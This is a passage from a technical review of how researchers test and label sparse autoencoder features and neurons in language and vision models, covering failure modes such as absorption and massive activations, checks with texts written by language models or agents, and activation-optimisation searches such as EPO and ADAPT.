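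A Python-error feature from such an SAE might contain a component of "Python". It would then be strongest on Python errors, weaker on other errors, and slightly active on Python code that works. Negative components are a particular problem for generated inputs, because a good test puts a concept in unusual contexts. If error messages and poetry rarely occur together in the training data, an error-message feature may contain a negative component of "poetry". The feature could then stay inactive on an error message inside a poem, and a researcher might wrongly conclude that it responds only to code.

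### Very large activations

In many models, a few numbers in the vector become enormous at certain tokens, often the first one. These *massive activations* help regulate which earlier tokens the model attends to, and depend little on what the text is about. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* reports that they can put up to 99.9 per cent of the variance in a layer's activity along a single direction. An SAE that rebuilds this direction accurately has a very low error, even if it rebuilds everything else badly. SAEs for Alibaba's Qwen-2.5-7B accounted for 99.96 per cent of the total variance but missed 33 per cent of the variance outside the dominant direction.

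One feature could represent the dominant direction, but several partly aligned features can also add up to it while their other components cancel out. A TopK SAE has no penalty on the size of activations, so its loss doesn't distinguish between these solutions, and each training run finds a different one. In GPT-2, an average of 47 of the 50 features whose removal most damaged the model's predictions had no counterpart in an SAE trained from another random start, compared with about 27 of 50 features chosen at random. On tokens with massive activations, features with some alignment to the dominant direction took up about 63 of the 64 active places in three of the models, leaving almost none for the content of the text.

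These features still get labels. In one test on the model Pythia-1.4B, labels for the hundred most important features predicted activation with a score of 0.55, where 0.5 is chance. After the researchers removed the dominant direction before training, the score for the new SAE's hundred most important features was 0.73. The problem barely affected the two Gemma-2 models, and plain ReLU SAEs with an activation penalty largely avoided it. Several public SAEs reduce it by rescaling the activity first.

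Some features in Llama models are active almost only on the first token of a text. In a test on generated inputs, such a feature's activation would stay much the same when the subject changes, but could change sharply when the same sentence moves to another position. Short generated texts make it easier to mistake such a feature for an abstract one, because the first token is a larger part of them. A feature that appears to be active on everything may only be responding to the start of each text.

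### Unrelated meanings that look like a broad concept

A feature can be active on many categories of input without representing anything those categories have in common. Peng and colleagues found one such feature in an SAE with about 4,000 features. It was active on mathematical transformations, electrical transformers and a question about whether Autobots are stronger than Decepticons, the rival robots in the *Transformers* films. Someone could easily mislabel it as an abstract feature for "change" or "transformation".

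Their largest SAE, with about 131,000 features, has separate features for the word "transform", the film franchise, electrical transformers, sequences of mathematical transformations and change in general. The question about robots activated the franchise feature but not the change feature. Many texts that activated the change feature did not activate the small SAE's feature, which is strong evidence against the abstract label. Peng and colleagues attribute the mixture to a shortage of features. When two concepts often occur together, a small SAE can save space by combining their directions, and here the word "transform" probably connects them.

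An ordinary label test can easily miss a feature's extra meanings. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, imagine a feature that activates on mentions of Socrates and Los Angeles, together about one token in 10,000. A small random sample may contain neither. The label "Socrates" would then score perfectly by predicting no activation in the sample, though it covers only one of the two subjects the feature responds to.

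Zhang and Wang also tested whether labels could be used to rank three passages by activation, across more than 600 SAEs. The rankings were exactly right 61.8 per cent of the time for the quarter of features that contributed most to the SAE's total activation, and 64.1 per cent of the time for the rest. The difference is small, and two of the seven SAE designs showed no significant gap, but the result is a reason not to assume that the features that look most important are the cleanest.

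Generated inputs reveal that a feature mixes several meanings when it is inactive on examples of the broader concept that fit none of those meanings. A feature for change should be active on text about a caterpillar becoming a butterfly, a town turning into a city, or a sauce being ruined. The "transform" feature would be inactive on most of these but active on text about electrical equipment and film robots.

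### Absorption and the gaps in a general feature

The opposite mistake is to conclude that an abstract feature is narrow because it is inactive on some examples of its concept. Chanin and colleagues found that the main "starts with S" feature worked well on most words starting with S but was inactive on "short", even though the model could spell that word. The feature for "short" was active instead.

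In *feature absorption*, a specific feature takes on the direction of a more general one, which then stays inactive. This follows from the penalty on activation. Whenever "short" occurs, a word that begins with S also occurs. Suppose that "short" and "begins with S" each have a direction of length 1, and that the two directions are at right angles. If the SAE has one feature for each, both have an activation of 1, and the penalty is $2\lambda$. The SAE could instead give the "short" feature the sum of the two directions, which has a length of $\sqrt{2}$, and leave the S feature inactive. The reconstruction is the same, but the penalty falls to about $1.41\lambda$.

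A simulation with four concepts isolated the cause. When the concepts occurred independently, the SAE recovered them all. When one concept occurred only alongside another, the feature for the more general concept stopped firing on inputs that contained the specific one. In Gemma-2-2B, removing the "short" feature's contribution made the model much worse at identifying the first letter of "short". After the researchers took out the part of the feature's direction that pointed towards "starts with S", removing the feature no longer had a significant effect. The information about the first letter was still present, but it was in the "short" feature instead of the general "starts with S" feature.

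Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones, and it was more common in wider and sparser SAEs. The finer division of the San Francisco feature in larger SAEs is an example of *feature splitting*. When an SAE has one feature for capital L and another for lowercase l, the two together still cover the original concept, and a researcher can see how the SAE has divided it. Absorption is harder to notice because the general feature still appears to represent the whole concept but fails to fire on some examples of it.

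Suppose a feature tracks mistakes of any kind, but the SAE also has a feature for wrong quantities in recipes, which has absorbed the general direction. The general feature would then be inactive on the salty "Sunday Bread" recipe, just as a Python-error feature would be. It could still be active on a wrong date in a history essay or a wrong note in a piece of music, if no specific feature covers those. Absorption should thus cause false negatives in common subjects, which are likely to have their own features, while the general feature stays active in more unusual ones. A feature limited to Python errors should be inactive on mistakes in all of these subjects.

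Sparsity can also push in the other direction. Zhang (2026), in *HiPACE*, considers a family such as fruit, with apples, bananas and pears as members, and an SAE with a fixed charge $\lambda$ for each active feature. If $n$ members are active together and each differs from the shared fruit direction by an amount $\alpha$, then a single fruit feature is cheaper than separate ones whenever

$$\lambda > \alpha^2\,\frac{n}{n-1}.$$

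The $n$ separate features add $n\lambda$ to the loss, while one shared feature adds $\lambda$ plus an error of $n\alpha^2$. The shared feature therefore gives the lower loss when $\lambda$ exceeds $2\alpha^2$ for a text with two members, or $1.25\alpha^2$ for a text with five. A feature that first appeared to be about apples would then also be active on bananas and plums, but not on carrots.

A concept can also be split across several features, each active in one context. Zhang and Wang call this *feature sharding*. An SAE might have one feature for colour in descriptions of clothes and another for colour elsewhere, both with nearly the same direction. In a set of feature pairs with similar directions, 21.5 per cent of pairs had features that were active at largely separate positions, and in another 15.3 per cent, one feature's active positions fell mostly within the other's. A shard is inactive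 on every generated text outside its context, as a narrow feature would be. Activations alone can't distinguish the two, so a researcher has to look for other features with a similar direction.

### Whether larger SAEs recover the general feature

Peng and colleagues (October 2026) give reasons to expect that abstract features become easier to find as SAEs grow, whereas they would become harder to find if absorption were a permanent effect of sparsity. Their proof assumes that every vector is a sum of a few *atomic features* from a very large fixed set, and that some further conditions hold on how these features occur together. It shows that an SAE with the right sparsity then recovers the most common atomic features first and adds rarer ones as it grows.

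They extend the result to families with one parent and two children, such as pets, dogs and cats. If $p_i$ is how often family $i$ occurs, an SAE with $m$ features recovers the activation patterns of all three members when

$$p_i \ge C\,T(\lfloor m/3 \rfloor).$$

$T(n)$ is the combined frequency of all families after the $n$ most common, and $C$ is a constant that doesn't depend on $m$. The divisor is 3 because each family needs three features. As the SAE grows, $T$ shrinks and more families meet the condition.

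As a small SAE grows, the parent feature can disappear and then return. With room for one feature, the SAE does best with a general pet feature. With room for two, it does best with "pet and dog" and "pet and cat", and no feature is active on all pets. With room for three, the pet feature returns alongside dog and cat features.

Peng and colleagues trained SAEs of nine sizes, from 512 to 131,072 features, on two embedding models, which turn a whole text into one vector. They observed this sequence in features for texts beginning with "a". The table shows, for each opening, the share of texts that activated the general "a" feature.

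| SAE size | "ah" | "ab" | "ap" | "as" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 100% | 96% | 88% | 99% |
| 2,048 | 100% | 24% | 34% | 39% |
| 131,072 | 100% | 95% | 93% | 98% |

In the middle SAE, separate features covered most texts beginning with "ab", "ap" and "as". A researcher who tested only that SAE might have labelled its general feature "texts beginning with *ah*". Across three hierarchies (letters, places and biological species), features matched both general and specific known categories best, on average, at one of the two largest SAE sizes.

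These results seem to conflict with those of Chanin and colleagues, who found more absorption in wider SAEs and concluded that changing size or sparsity was unlikely to solve the problem. The two studies looked at different ranges, and Chanin and colleagues' public SAEs may have been in the middle of the sequence. Sparsity probably also explains much of the difference. Peng and colleagues allowed 32 active features in their smallest SAEs and 128 in their largest, and the dip in the table disappeared when they allowed 128 in the smaller SAEs too. Their evidence supports larger SAEs with enough active features, but a larger SAE that is too sparse may still have the gaps. They have not tested the predictions on the token-by-token activity of language models, where most feature labels come from.

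SAEs designed for hierarchies are another possible remedy. *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram* (2026) cites simulations in which standard SAEs absorb parent features and nested, or Matryoshka, SAEs do so less. In a nested SAE, smaller groups of features must also rebuild the vector without the rest, so training favors general features that fire across their whole concept.

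A researcher can test for absorption by running the same generated texts through a larger SAE with a suitable L0. If absorption caused the misses, the closest matching feature should be active on the examples that the original feature missed. If the original feature represents only Python errors, its closest match should still be inactive on the salty recipe.

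## Test inputs written by a language model

Checking a feature for absorption or another fault can require dozens of new texts, which a language model can write in seconds. The model can start from the feature's activating examples, without a label, and write similar texts to test whether the feature is reliable on the kind of text where researchers first saw it. It can also start from a hypothesis about what the feature tracks and write some texts that should activate the feature and some that shouldn't. Measuring breadth requires a hypothesis, because somebody has to decide which texts outside the original category should activate the feature.

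### More texts like the examples

In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) avoided using labels to measure sensitivity and gave the writing model only examples. If a model writes texts from a label and the feature is inactive on them, the cause could be either a wrong label or an unreliable feature.

For each feature, the researchers searched two million tokens of text and collected 15 activating snippets. Ten had the highest activations, and they sampled the other five with a preference for higher activations. Each snippet included ten tokens on either side of the activating token. They marked the activating tokens and asked GPT-4.1-mini for new texts, all in one request because separate requests gave less varied texts. A feature's sensitivity score is the share of ten new texts that activate it. For example, a watermelon feature that activates on nine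 of ten new texts about watermelons scores 0.9.

The main study began with 10,000 features from an SAE with about a million features, trained on Gemma-2-2B. It kept the 2,061 that had at least 15 examples in the two million tokens and were activated by at least 90 per cent of their snippets even without the rest of the passage. The second filter matters because a feature that needs a paragraph of context would fail on short new texts and look unreliable. But it also excludes such features, and abstract features are probably more likely than word detectors to need that much context. Tian and colleagues acknowledge that the filter may favour simpler features.

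Most of the remaining features scored well. Among 1,347 whose labels scored at least 0.9 on an automated test, 82 had a sensitivity of 0.5 or less, and 23 had 0.2 or less. These sensitivity scores are rough because each is based on only ten texts. A feature that is active on 80 per cent of suitable texts would score 0.5 or less about 3 per cent of the time by chance, so some of the 82 may be more sensitive than they look. It would score 0.2 or less fewer than once in 10,000 times, so chance can't explain most of the 23.

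Bad writing could also explain low scores, so the researchers ran a check on features with good labels. Annotators compared 102 texts with a feature's activating examples, without knowing where each text came from. They rated 79 per cent of the 62 generated texts that had failed to activate the feature "indistinguishable" from the examples, compared with 83 per cent of 24 true examples. They rated all 16 texts written for other features weakly related or unrelated. With only 24 true examples, the check could have missed a modest difference, but bad writing is unlikely to explain most of the failures.

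The test doesn't show why the features were inactive. They may be erratic, or their examples may share a narrower property that neither GPT-4.1-mini nor the annotators noticed. In the second case, a feature could still respond reliably to that property.

Some failures came from the position of the word that should have activated the feature. In about 30 per cent of the new texts, five or fewer tokens came before this word, and these texts failed more often. Three of the eight well-labelled features that scored zero may have done so because their texts began with the word. Asking the language model to write a sentence before the one containing the word should help.

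The generated texts are also a little repetitive. Two generated texts for the same feature shared a run of at least two tokens 27.9 per cent of the time, compared with 18.0 per cent for two real examples. The difference is small, but ten texts that reuse the same phrases provide less evidence than ten independent ones.

Average sensitivity fell from 0.92–0.94 in SAEs with about 65,000 features to 0.85–0.87 in those with a million. Smaller SAEs of seven designs, including nested ones, showed the same trend. At a given size, SAEs with more active features per token had higher sensitivity, which fits the earlier evidence that many SAEs are too sparse. The decline with size is harder to reconcile with Peng and colleagues' finding that larger SAEs recover general features. The results may differ partly because Peng and colleagues measured coverage of known categories, while Tian and colleagues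 measured coverage of texts that resemble a feature's own examples. A very large SAE may distinguish among those texts in ways a reader can't see.

### Why a reliable feature may still be narrow

The prompt required GPT-4.1-mini to keep every trait the examples shared and to avoid new kinds of variation. Given the examples for a Python-error feature, it would write more Python errors, most of them probably containing the word "Error". The feature would score close to 1 whether it tracked Python errors, mistakes of any kind or just that word. A feature that was active on every text would also score 1, because the design includes no texts on which a feature should be inactive.

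In early trials, adding an automatically written label to the prompt made the new texts less likely to activate the feature. Tian and colleagues think some labels were too general, so the writer strayed from what the feature responds to. This is a problem when testing reliability, but a test of breadth needs texts that fit the label and differ from the examples. If those texts activate the feature, the label has predicted something the examples couldn't have shown. For a test of breadth, giving the writer only the label is better, because the examples may contain the cue.

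### Agents that revise their hypotheses

*SAGE* (Han, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that uses GPT-5 at every stage. GPT-5 first reads the ten examples that activate a feature most strongly and proposes four hypotheses, at least one of which must predict what will *not* activate the feature. It then writes a test text for each hypothesis, and the system runs the text through the model under study and records the feature's activation. Based on the result, GPT-5 accepts, rejects or refines the hypothesis, or keeps it and tries another text. Before writing a final label, it reviews all the results and can ask for more tests, including negative ones.

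One feature of Gemma-2-2B had a public label about multithreading synchronization, which stops parts of a program from interfering with each other when they share data. GPT-5 wrote code that used a lock in Python, `mutex` in C++ and `synchronized` in Java, and the feature was active on all three. It was inactive on a sentence about someone turning the lock on a door. Because the C++ and Java terms don't contain the word "lock", these few inputs test whether the feature responds to the concept or just to the word. The feature seems to be abstract across programming languages, though not beyond code.

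Other features were much narrower than their labels. One had a public label about Java exceptions, especially those for invalid arguments. SAGE's tests suggested that it detects the string "IllegalArgument" and is only weakly active on "Exception". Another was supposed to respond to English contractions ending in "n't", but it was active on "can't" and not on "won't" or "don't".

Many of the published examples end with a particular word or string. The features may be that narrow, but the test format could also contribute. When GPT-5 requests extra tests, it is instructed to use simple sentences of three to ten words. A sentence that short can include "can't" but can seldom hold a flawed argument or a recipe with a hidden mistake, so the format makes word detectors easier to confirm than abstract concepts.

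Han and colleagues tested 120 features from three models. They had a language model write sentences from each label alone, then measured *generative accuracy*, the share of sentences that activated the feature to more than half its highest known value. Averaged over the 12 combinations of model and layer, it was 0.59 for SAGE's labels and 0.30 for the public ones. SAGE's labels had a smaller advantage in predicting activations on existing text, with a correlation of 0.71 compared with 0.64 for the public labels.

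Generative accuracy measures only whether sentences written from a label activate the feature, so a label that is too narrow can still score well. If a feature responds to all Java exceptions but its label mentions only "IllegalArgument", sentences containing that string would still activate it. The large improvement means that SAGE's labels identify things that reliably activate the features, but the labels may still omit other things that do.

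### Writing text for neurons

The same caution applies to *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues), which the interpretability company Goodfire published in November 2026. The paper studied individual neurons of the model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B instead of SAE features. Research agents ran experiments on each neuron and wrote a description of it. Using the descriptions, a model could write texts that activated the neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

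This is impressive evidence that the descriptions identify what drives strong activations. It also means that even a very large dataset search can miss a neuron's strongest inputs. But a model could exceed the collection's strongest activations by packing many strong triggers into a few lines, which would reveal little about the neuron's breadth. Optimisation procedures can also find strong inputs without starting from a description.

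The descriptions did well on two other tests. A judge model used them to distinguish passages that activate a neuron from random text, with 95 per cent accuracy. Tigges and colleagues also removed a neuron's activity and replaced it with activity predicted from the description. In the range of strong activations, this recovered 73 per cent of the restorable damage to the model. Predicting the size of each strong activation is harder than recognising active passages, so the 73 per cent is better evidence that the descriptions are precise.

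### Texts just outside the label

A good way to find out whether a label is too narrow is to write texts that fall just outside it. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Input to Output*, build this into their score for an agent called DAFI. A language model writes positive texts that fit the label and boundary texts that are close in meaning but don't fit it. If $A$ is the share of positive texts that activate the feature and $B$ is the share of boundary texts that leave it inactive, the score is

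$$S = \frac{2AB}{A+B}.$$

This is a harmonic mean, which stays low unless both shares are high. Suppose a feature activates on mistakes of any kind but is labelled "Python errors". Every positive text would activate it, so $A$ would be 1. If the boundary texts were mistakes in Java, spreadsheets and arithmetic, perhaps only one in ten would leave it inactive. $B$ would then be 0.1 and the score about 0.18, even though the label would have perfect generative accuracy. The boundary texts that activated the feature would also suggest a better label.

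On 100 features of Gemma-2-2B, DAFI's labels scored 91.4 per cent and SAGE's scored 78.3 per cent. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, reached 94.0 per cent on 25 features with no budget limit, but it used about 13.3 million tokens per feature, compared with 0.76 million for DAFI.

The score depends on the boundary texts. DeepSeek-V4-Pro produced DAFI's hypotheses and was also the main evaluator. A model that labels a feature "Python errors" may write working Python code as the boundary text and never write a recipe. The feature would stay inactive on the working code, so the label would score well despite being far too narrow. The same problem arises in scoring what features do to the model's output, and Liu and colleagues checked those scores with a second model, GPT-5.6-Sol. Boundary texts from a second model would be just as useful for checking the input scores.

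DAFI can also work without a dataset by putting every token in the model's vocabulary into a short template, such as "The" followed by the token, and recording which tokens activate the feature. Labels that started from this search reached 88.5 per cent after refinement, close to the 91.4 per cent for labels that started from dataset examples. The search can find words that a dataset lacks, but it can't find a concept that takes a whole sentence to express.

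### Whether revision improves a label

The agent in *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* writes 12 texts that should activate a feature and 12 matched texts that shouldn't. It ranks competing labels by their average rank across seven measures. A revised label ranked first for 64 per cent of features with GPT-4o mini, 79 per cent with Gemini 2.5 Pro and 83 per cent with Claude 4 Sonnet.

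These win rates don't show that a typical revision is better than the original label, because up to four revised labels competed with one original. If all five were equally good, a revised label would come first 80 per cent of the time, which is about how often one did with Gemini and Claude. With GPT-4o mini, the original came first more often than any single revision did.

Some revisions clearly helped. One feature's original label described expressions of knowledge and understanding in technology and troubleshooting. Every revised label added that the text was in informal French, a property of the examples that the first reading had missed. The study also warns that agents are generally worse at writing informative tests for abstract or context-dependent features.

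### Testing the agents on texts they didn't write

*SAEScientist-Bench* (Tan, He and colleagues, 2026) reversed the task. It asked an agent to find the best feature for a given concept, such as Portuguese text or reports of clinical symptoms, among the 131,072 in an SAE for Google's Gemma-2-9B-IT. The agent wrote its own test texts and read the activations. The researchers then tested its choice on texts it had not seen. Some contained the concept, and the rest were controls that were either unrelated to it or easy to confuse with it, such as English text about Portuguese.

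Ten agent configurations each ran three times on each of 20 concepts. The selectivity score is 100 if every text with the concept activates the feature more than every control does, and 0 if the ordering is no better than chance. The best agent, using Kimi K3, averaged 92.9, and features chosen by experts averaged 98.9. The agents did much worse at finding features that changed the model's output in the intended way.

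Some agents designed good controls. While looking for a cat feature, Claude Opus 5 found a candidate that activated at 32.92 on a sentence about cats. It then tried "Copycat killer", which gave 44.00, and "Catalytic converter", which gave 24.54. The agent rejected the candidate because it was responding to the letters "cat".

Other agents wrote good controls and then misread the results. GLM-5.2 was looking for a feature for clinical symptoms, and the one it chose had an activation of 70.25 on a medical history without any symptoms. It called this activation negligible and submitted the feature, which probably responds to the format of clinical documents. Claude Opus 5 made a similar mistake when it submitted a feature for Portuguese whose activation was higher on the English translation of a text (4.50) than on the Portuguese original (3.81). An agent is less likely to dismiss a bad result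 if it has to state beforehand what activation would count against its hypothesis.

The unseen texts revealed faults that the agents had missed when testing with their own texts. The Portuguese features that Claude Sonnet 5, Grok 4.6 and GPT-5.6 Luna chose were inactive on a Portuguese passage about rain but active on an English warranty statement. Writing more texts didn't guarantee a better choice of feature. GPT-5.6 Sol wrote roughly 115 different texts per concept and scored 90.0 for selectivity, while Kimi K3 wrote roughly 39 and scored 92.9. An agent can write a hundred texts based on the same assumptions, so the final set of test texts should come from another model or a person who hasn't seen the earlier tests.

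The result also depends on how a researcher combines a text's token activations into one number. In one Portuguese test, a single loanword in a control text gave an activation of 5.56, while a full Portuguese sentence stayed around 2.96 per token. Tan and colleagues therefore averaged each text's three highest activations, which reduced the effect of isolated words. This suits a language feature, which should be active throughout a sentence, but it could hide a feature that is active only at the exact point where something goes wrong.

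### Moving outward one step at a time

If a Python-error feature is inactive on a story about a man who posts his keys, its limit could be anywhere between Python and everyday life. A sequence of texts that moves away from the category in small steps can locate the limit more precisely. A prompt for such a sequence could read:

> For each setting below, write ten pairs of short texts. The first text in each pair contains a mistake. The second is the same text with the mistake corrected and as few other changes as possible. Put the mistake in the second half, and let the text continue for a few words afterwards. Nobody in the text may notice the mistake or comment on it. Do not use "error", "mistake", "wrong", "fail", "bug", "oops" or any apology. Use a different topic and opening for each pair. The settings are Python code, code in another language, a spreadsheet formula, a sum in ordinary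 prose, general knowledge, and a practical slip in a story.

The table gives the core of one pair for each setting. The first four settings all use the same mistake, halving only the second number when taking an average.

| Setting | With the mistake | Corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Python | `def average(a, b): return a + b / 2` | `def average(a, b): return (a + b) / 2` |
| JavaScript | `const average = (a, b) => a + b / 2;` | `const average = (a, b) => (a + b) / 2;` |
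| Spreadsheet | Average price: `=A1+A2/2` | Average price: `=(A1+A2)/2` |
| Sum in prose | The tickets cost £10 and £20, so the average price was £20. | The tickets cost £10 and £20, so the average price was £15. |
| General knowledge | We sat on the beach and watched the sun set in the east. | We sat on the beach and watched the sun set in the west. |
| Practical slip | He dropped his keys into the postbox and put the letter in his pocket. | He dropped the letter into the postbox and put his keys in his pocket. |

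A feature for mistakes of any kind should be more active on the first text than on the second in every row. If the difference disappears in the rows after the spreadsheet example, the feature may track mistakes in formulas and code. If both texts in a pair activate it equally, it is responding to something they share, such as the subject or the notation. If it doesn't respond to the sunset example but does respond to the postbox example, absorption may be the cause.

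The pairs also help when the language model adds an unrequested cue. A model prompted to include a mistake may also have a character notice it, or add a word such as "unfortunately". The list of forbidden words excludes only the cues that the researcher thought of. But if an unexpected cue appears in both versions, it can't be the reason that only one of them activates the feature.

Someone still has to read the pairs, without seeing the activations, to check that only one text in each contains a mistake. The model under study also has to be able to detect the mistake. If a small model can't detect that the sum is wrong, even a perfect mistake feature would be inactive, so it is worth prompting the model to pick the correct text in each pair.

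### Generated images

Image generators can test vision models in a similar way. *CoSy* (2024) describes a method that generates images from a neuron's label and compares the neuron's activation on them with its activation on natural images of random concepts. Zaigrajew, Piechota and colleagues (2026), in *LINE*, turned this into a loop in which a language model proposes a concept, an image generator produces five images of it, and the neuron's average activation on those images becomes the concept's score. The language model then receives the scores and proposes another concept, usually ten times. For example, it might propose "red fruit" after "strawberry" and "cherry". In a final step, it proposes a broader concept that covers the three highest-scoring concepts so far.

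That last step is a direct attempt to find an abstract label, but the scoring favors narrower ones because LINE returns the concept with the highest average activation. If a neuron responds very strongly to strawberries and fairly strongly to other red fruit, LINE will return "strawberry". The full list of scores is therefore better evidence of breadth than the top label. The generator may also draw strawberries when asked for red fruit. A more careful test would prompt for redcurrants and pomegranates by name, with red balls and green apples as controls.

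LINE and *CoSy* examine neurons, but the same tests would suit SAE features in vision models. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Scientifically Rigorous Interpretation of Vision Models*, Stevens, Chao and colleagues (2025) found a feature in CLIP, a model trained on images and their captions, that is active on car accidents, plane crashes and cartoon crashes. It is also active on damaged metal in general, which could explain its activity on many of the crash photographs. Generated images could separate the two explanations by showing, for example, a cyclist upside down in a hedge (a crash with little or no damaged metal) or a crushed drinks can (damaged metal without a crash).

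Stevens and colleagues also show why a few successful test images aren't enough to identify a feature. A feature in another model, DINOv2, was active on pictures of Brazil, but the dataset images that activated it most were of lamps. Anyone who looked only at the pictures of Brazil would have mislabeled it.

An image editor can make pairs like those in the table by changing only one object, but it may also change the background or the lighting. *Uncovering Faithfulness Gaps in VLMs via Explanation-Driven Counterfactual Testing* (2026) describes a check that marks the region the edit should affect, then requires enough change inside it and very little outside.

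Picking the best of many generated inputs can also raise the response when the hypothesis is wrong. *Letting the neural code speak* (2026), a study of monkeys' visual neurons, controlled for this. The researchers generated images from a verbal hypothesis, tried many rotated and shifted copies of each on a computer model of the neuron, and kept the copy with the highest predicted response. They then repeated the search on images chosen without the hypothesis, and the responses stayed close to the median for ordinary images. An agent that keeps the best of 20 texts for its hypothesis needs the same control, using the best of 20 texts on an unrelated subject.

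## Test inputs found by optimising for activation

A language model can only write test texts for hypotheses that it or a researcher has proposed. An optimisation procedure works without a hypothesis, starting from an arbitrary input, changing it repeatedly and keeping the changes that raise the feature's activation. The result may lead researchers to an explanation that nobody had considered, but it may also be a meaningless string that happens to activate the feature.

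### From images to text

The approach comes from research on image models, where it is called *feature visualisation*. In *Feature Visualization*, Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017) started with random noise. They calculated how a small change to each pixel would affect a neuron's activation, adjusted the pixels slightly to raise the activation, and repeated these two steps many times. They argue that this separates what causes a neuron to activate from what merely accompanies the cause in a dataset.

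One neuron's optimised image looked like the top of a dog's head, including the eyes. The researchers then optimised several images together, with a reward for differences between them. Some of the new images had no eyes, which suggested that the neuron responded mostly to the texture of fur. Dataset images broadly confirmed this, including one of a spoon with a texture and colour similar to dog fur. This check against real images was necessary because the reward for variety can also introduce irrelevant details.

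Text is harder to optimise than images because tokens can't be changed gradually the way pixel values can. An optimiser can gradually adjust the vectors that represent tokens inside the model, but the real tokens nearest to the adjusted vectors may activate the feature only weakly. The methods below therefore search among real tokens.

### Evolutionary Prompt Optimization

Thompson, Straznickas and Sklar (2024), in *Fluent Dreaming for Language Models*, introduced Evolutionary Prompt Optimization (EPO), which searches for strings that are both strongly activating and fluent. It scores a string $t$ by

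$$L_\lambda(t) = f(t) - \lambda H(t).$$

Here $f(t)$ is the activation and $H(t)$ is the *cross-entropy*, which measures how surprising a language model finds each token on average, given the tokens before it. Fluent text has a low cross-entropy. A larger $\lambda$ gives fluency more weight. Nobody knows the best $\lambda$ for a feature in advance, so EPO uses eight values at once, from 0.1 to 10. The search on the open model Pythia-12B went as follows:

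1. Start with eight random strings of 12 tokens.
2. For each position in each string, use the gradient of the score to estimate which replacement tokens would help most, and keep the best 512.
3. Make 32 copies of each string, and in each copy replace one token with one of these candidates.
4. Run all the copies through the model to measure their actual activation and cross-entropy.
5. For each value of $\lambda$, keep the copy with the highest score, then return to step 2.

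The search ran for 300 rounds. Every 30 rounds it kept only one string and rebuilt the rest from it, because searches of this kind often get stuck. The output is a *Pareto frontier*, the set of strings for which the search found no other string with both higher activation and greater fluency. Three strings from one neuron's frontier show the trade-off.

| String | Activation | Cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|
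| KESTON has not escaped entirely un | 4.61 | 4.0 |
| TeV. Yet our own modest sum was not entirely escaped un | 6.00 | 6.5 |
| WEabINGTON ration per-It hardware not escaped entirely un | 6.78 | 9.6 |

For comparison, 12-token pieces of ordinary text had an average cross-entropy of 3.7, with a standard deviation of 1.1. All three strings contain "not", "escaped" and "entirely" and end in "un", probably the start of a word such as "unscathed". These shared words are weak evidence of what the neuron responds to, because strings from a single run can inherit the same words from a common ancestor.

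Thompson and colleagues studied another neuron more thoroughly, with 60 runs. It responded to "for example", "i.e.", the Spanish "ejemplo" and the misspelling "exmaple". Strings that combined several of these, such as "ie for example", often activated it strongly, and a dataset would rarely contain them.

Shabalin, Tan and colleagues (2024) applied EPO to SAE features in *Evolutionary Prompt Optimization for SAE Feature Visualization*. They had thought that one feature of Google's first Gemma model responded to things being prohibited, but the optimised strings were mostly about meetings, so they concluded that their first interpretation was probably wrong. For a feature that responds to repeated tokens, one of the best strings included "shenan", which was not repeated. They suspected that the search had picked this token because it was connected to the feature's effect on the output.

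Their Gemma experiments also optimised how far the model's vector pointed along the feature's decoder direction. This differs slightly from the feature's activation, which is computed with the encoder. In the earlier toy example, the vector (3, 4) scores 3 along feature A's direction, but A's activation is 0. A search for test inputs should therefore optimise the encoder's output, or at least check it at the end.

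### ContextBench and ADAPT

EPO changes one token at a time, so it can't easily reach a better text that requires several changes at once. *ContextBench* (Graham, Stevinson and colleagues, 2025) tests two remedies. Every 50 rounds in EPO-Assist, GPT-4o reads the current strings, ranked by activation, and writes new ones, including grammatical paraphrases of the best. Every 15 rounds, EPO-Inpainting keeps the quarter of tokens with the highest activations and a random selection of the others. LLaDA, a language model that can fill gaps anywhere in a text, then rewrites the rest.

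The benchmark has 205 SAE features from Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B, chosen to vary in how often they are active, how many words activate them and how much of a passage they cover. The main comparison used the 102 Gemma features and only counted texts with a cross-entropy between 3 and 9. All three versions of EPO beat the strongest dataset examples on about 95 per cent or more of the features. EPO-Inpainting beat standard EPO on 60 per cent (confidence interval about 50 to 70 per cent), so the improvement is probably real but may be small. Both remedies helped most with features that respond to a wide range of words, which is encouraging for finding abstract features.

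GPT-4o working alone, with each feature's label and top-activating examples, produced higher activations than the strongest dataset examples on only 17 per cent of features. It got no feedback on its texts' activations, so the comparison doesn't show that optimisation is better than agents that test and revise their own texts.

One feature's top-activating examples suggested that it responded to recent celebrities, but the optimised texts activated it more strongly by mentioning famous people from the past, so the original category was probably too narrow. Another feature had a misleading public label and responded mostly to the number "1".

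*ADAPT* (Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins, 2025) focuses on how often these searches get stuck. The method starts with single tokens and extends them with tokens that the model considers likely, keeping the strings that activate the feature most. It then improves ten strings in three separate groups, so that variations on one string can't replace all the others. On average, half of the changes use EPO's gradient estimate, and the rest use the model's predictions of likely tokens. The mixture is useful because the gradient doesn't reliably identify good replacements. In one test, useful replacements were spread almost evenly across the gradient's ranking, although the top-ranked ones included more of the largest improvements.

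On 486 features from six layers of Gemma-2-2B, ADAPT reached a higher activation than EPO on 78.6 per cent. It beat a simpler gradient search without a fluency penalty on 70.4 per cent, and a search that only adds likely tokens on 84.0 per cent. These comparisons ignored fluency, which put EPO at a disadvantage because much of its search goes towards fluent inputs. Cardoso and colleagues did not compare ADAPT with EPO-Assist or EPO-Inpainting, so the two studies don't establish which method is best.

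Three raters also judged how clearly the optimised strings for 60 features showed each feature's pattern, and ADAPT's strings were rated highest. The raters had already seen an explanation of the feature and its top-activating examples, so they only had to recognise the pattern, which is easier than discovering it. The top rating, 5, also required a close match to those examples. A clear pattern in a different language or subject received a 4, although it would be more useful for testing a feature's breadth.

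### Searching outside the known category

A search for the highest activation favours narrow explanations, as LINE's scoring does. It would tend to return Python errors even if the feature also responded to other mistakes. A better search would keep the activation reasonably high while moving the text as far as possible from Python.

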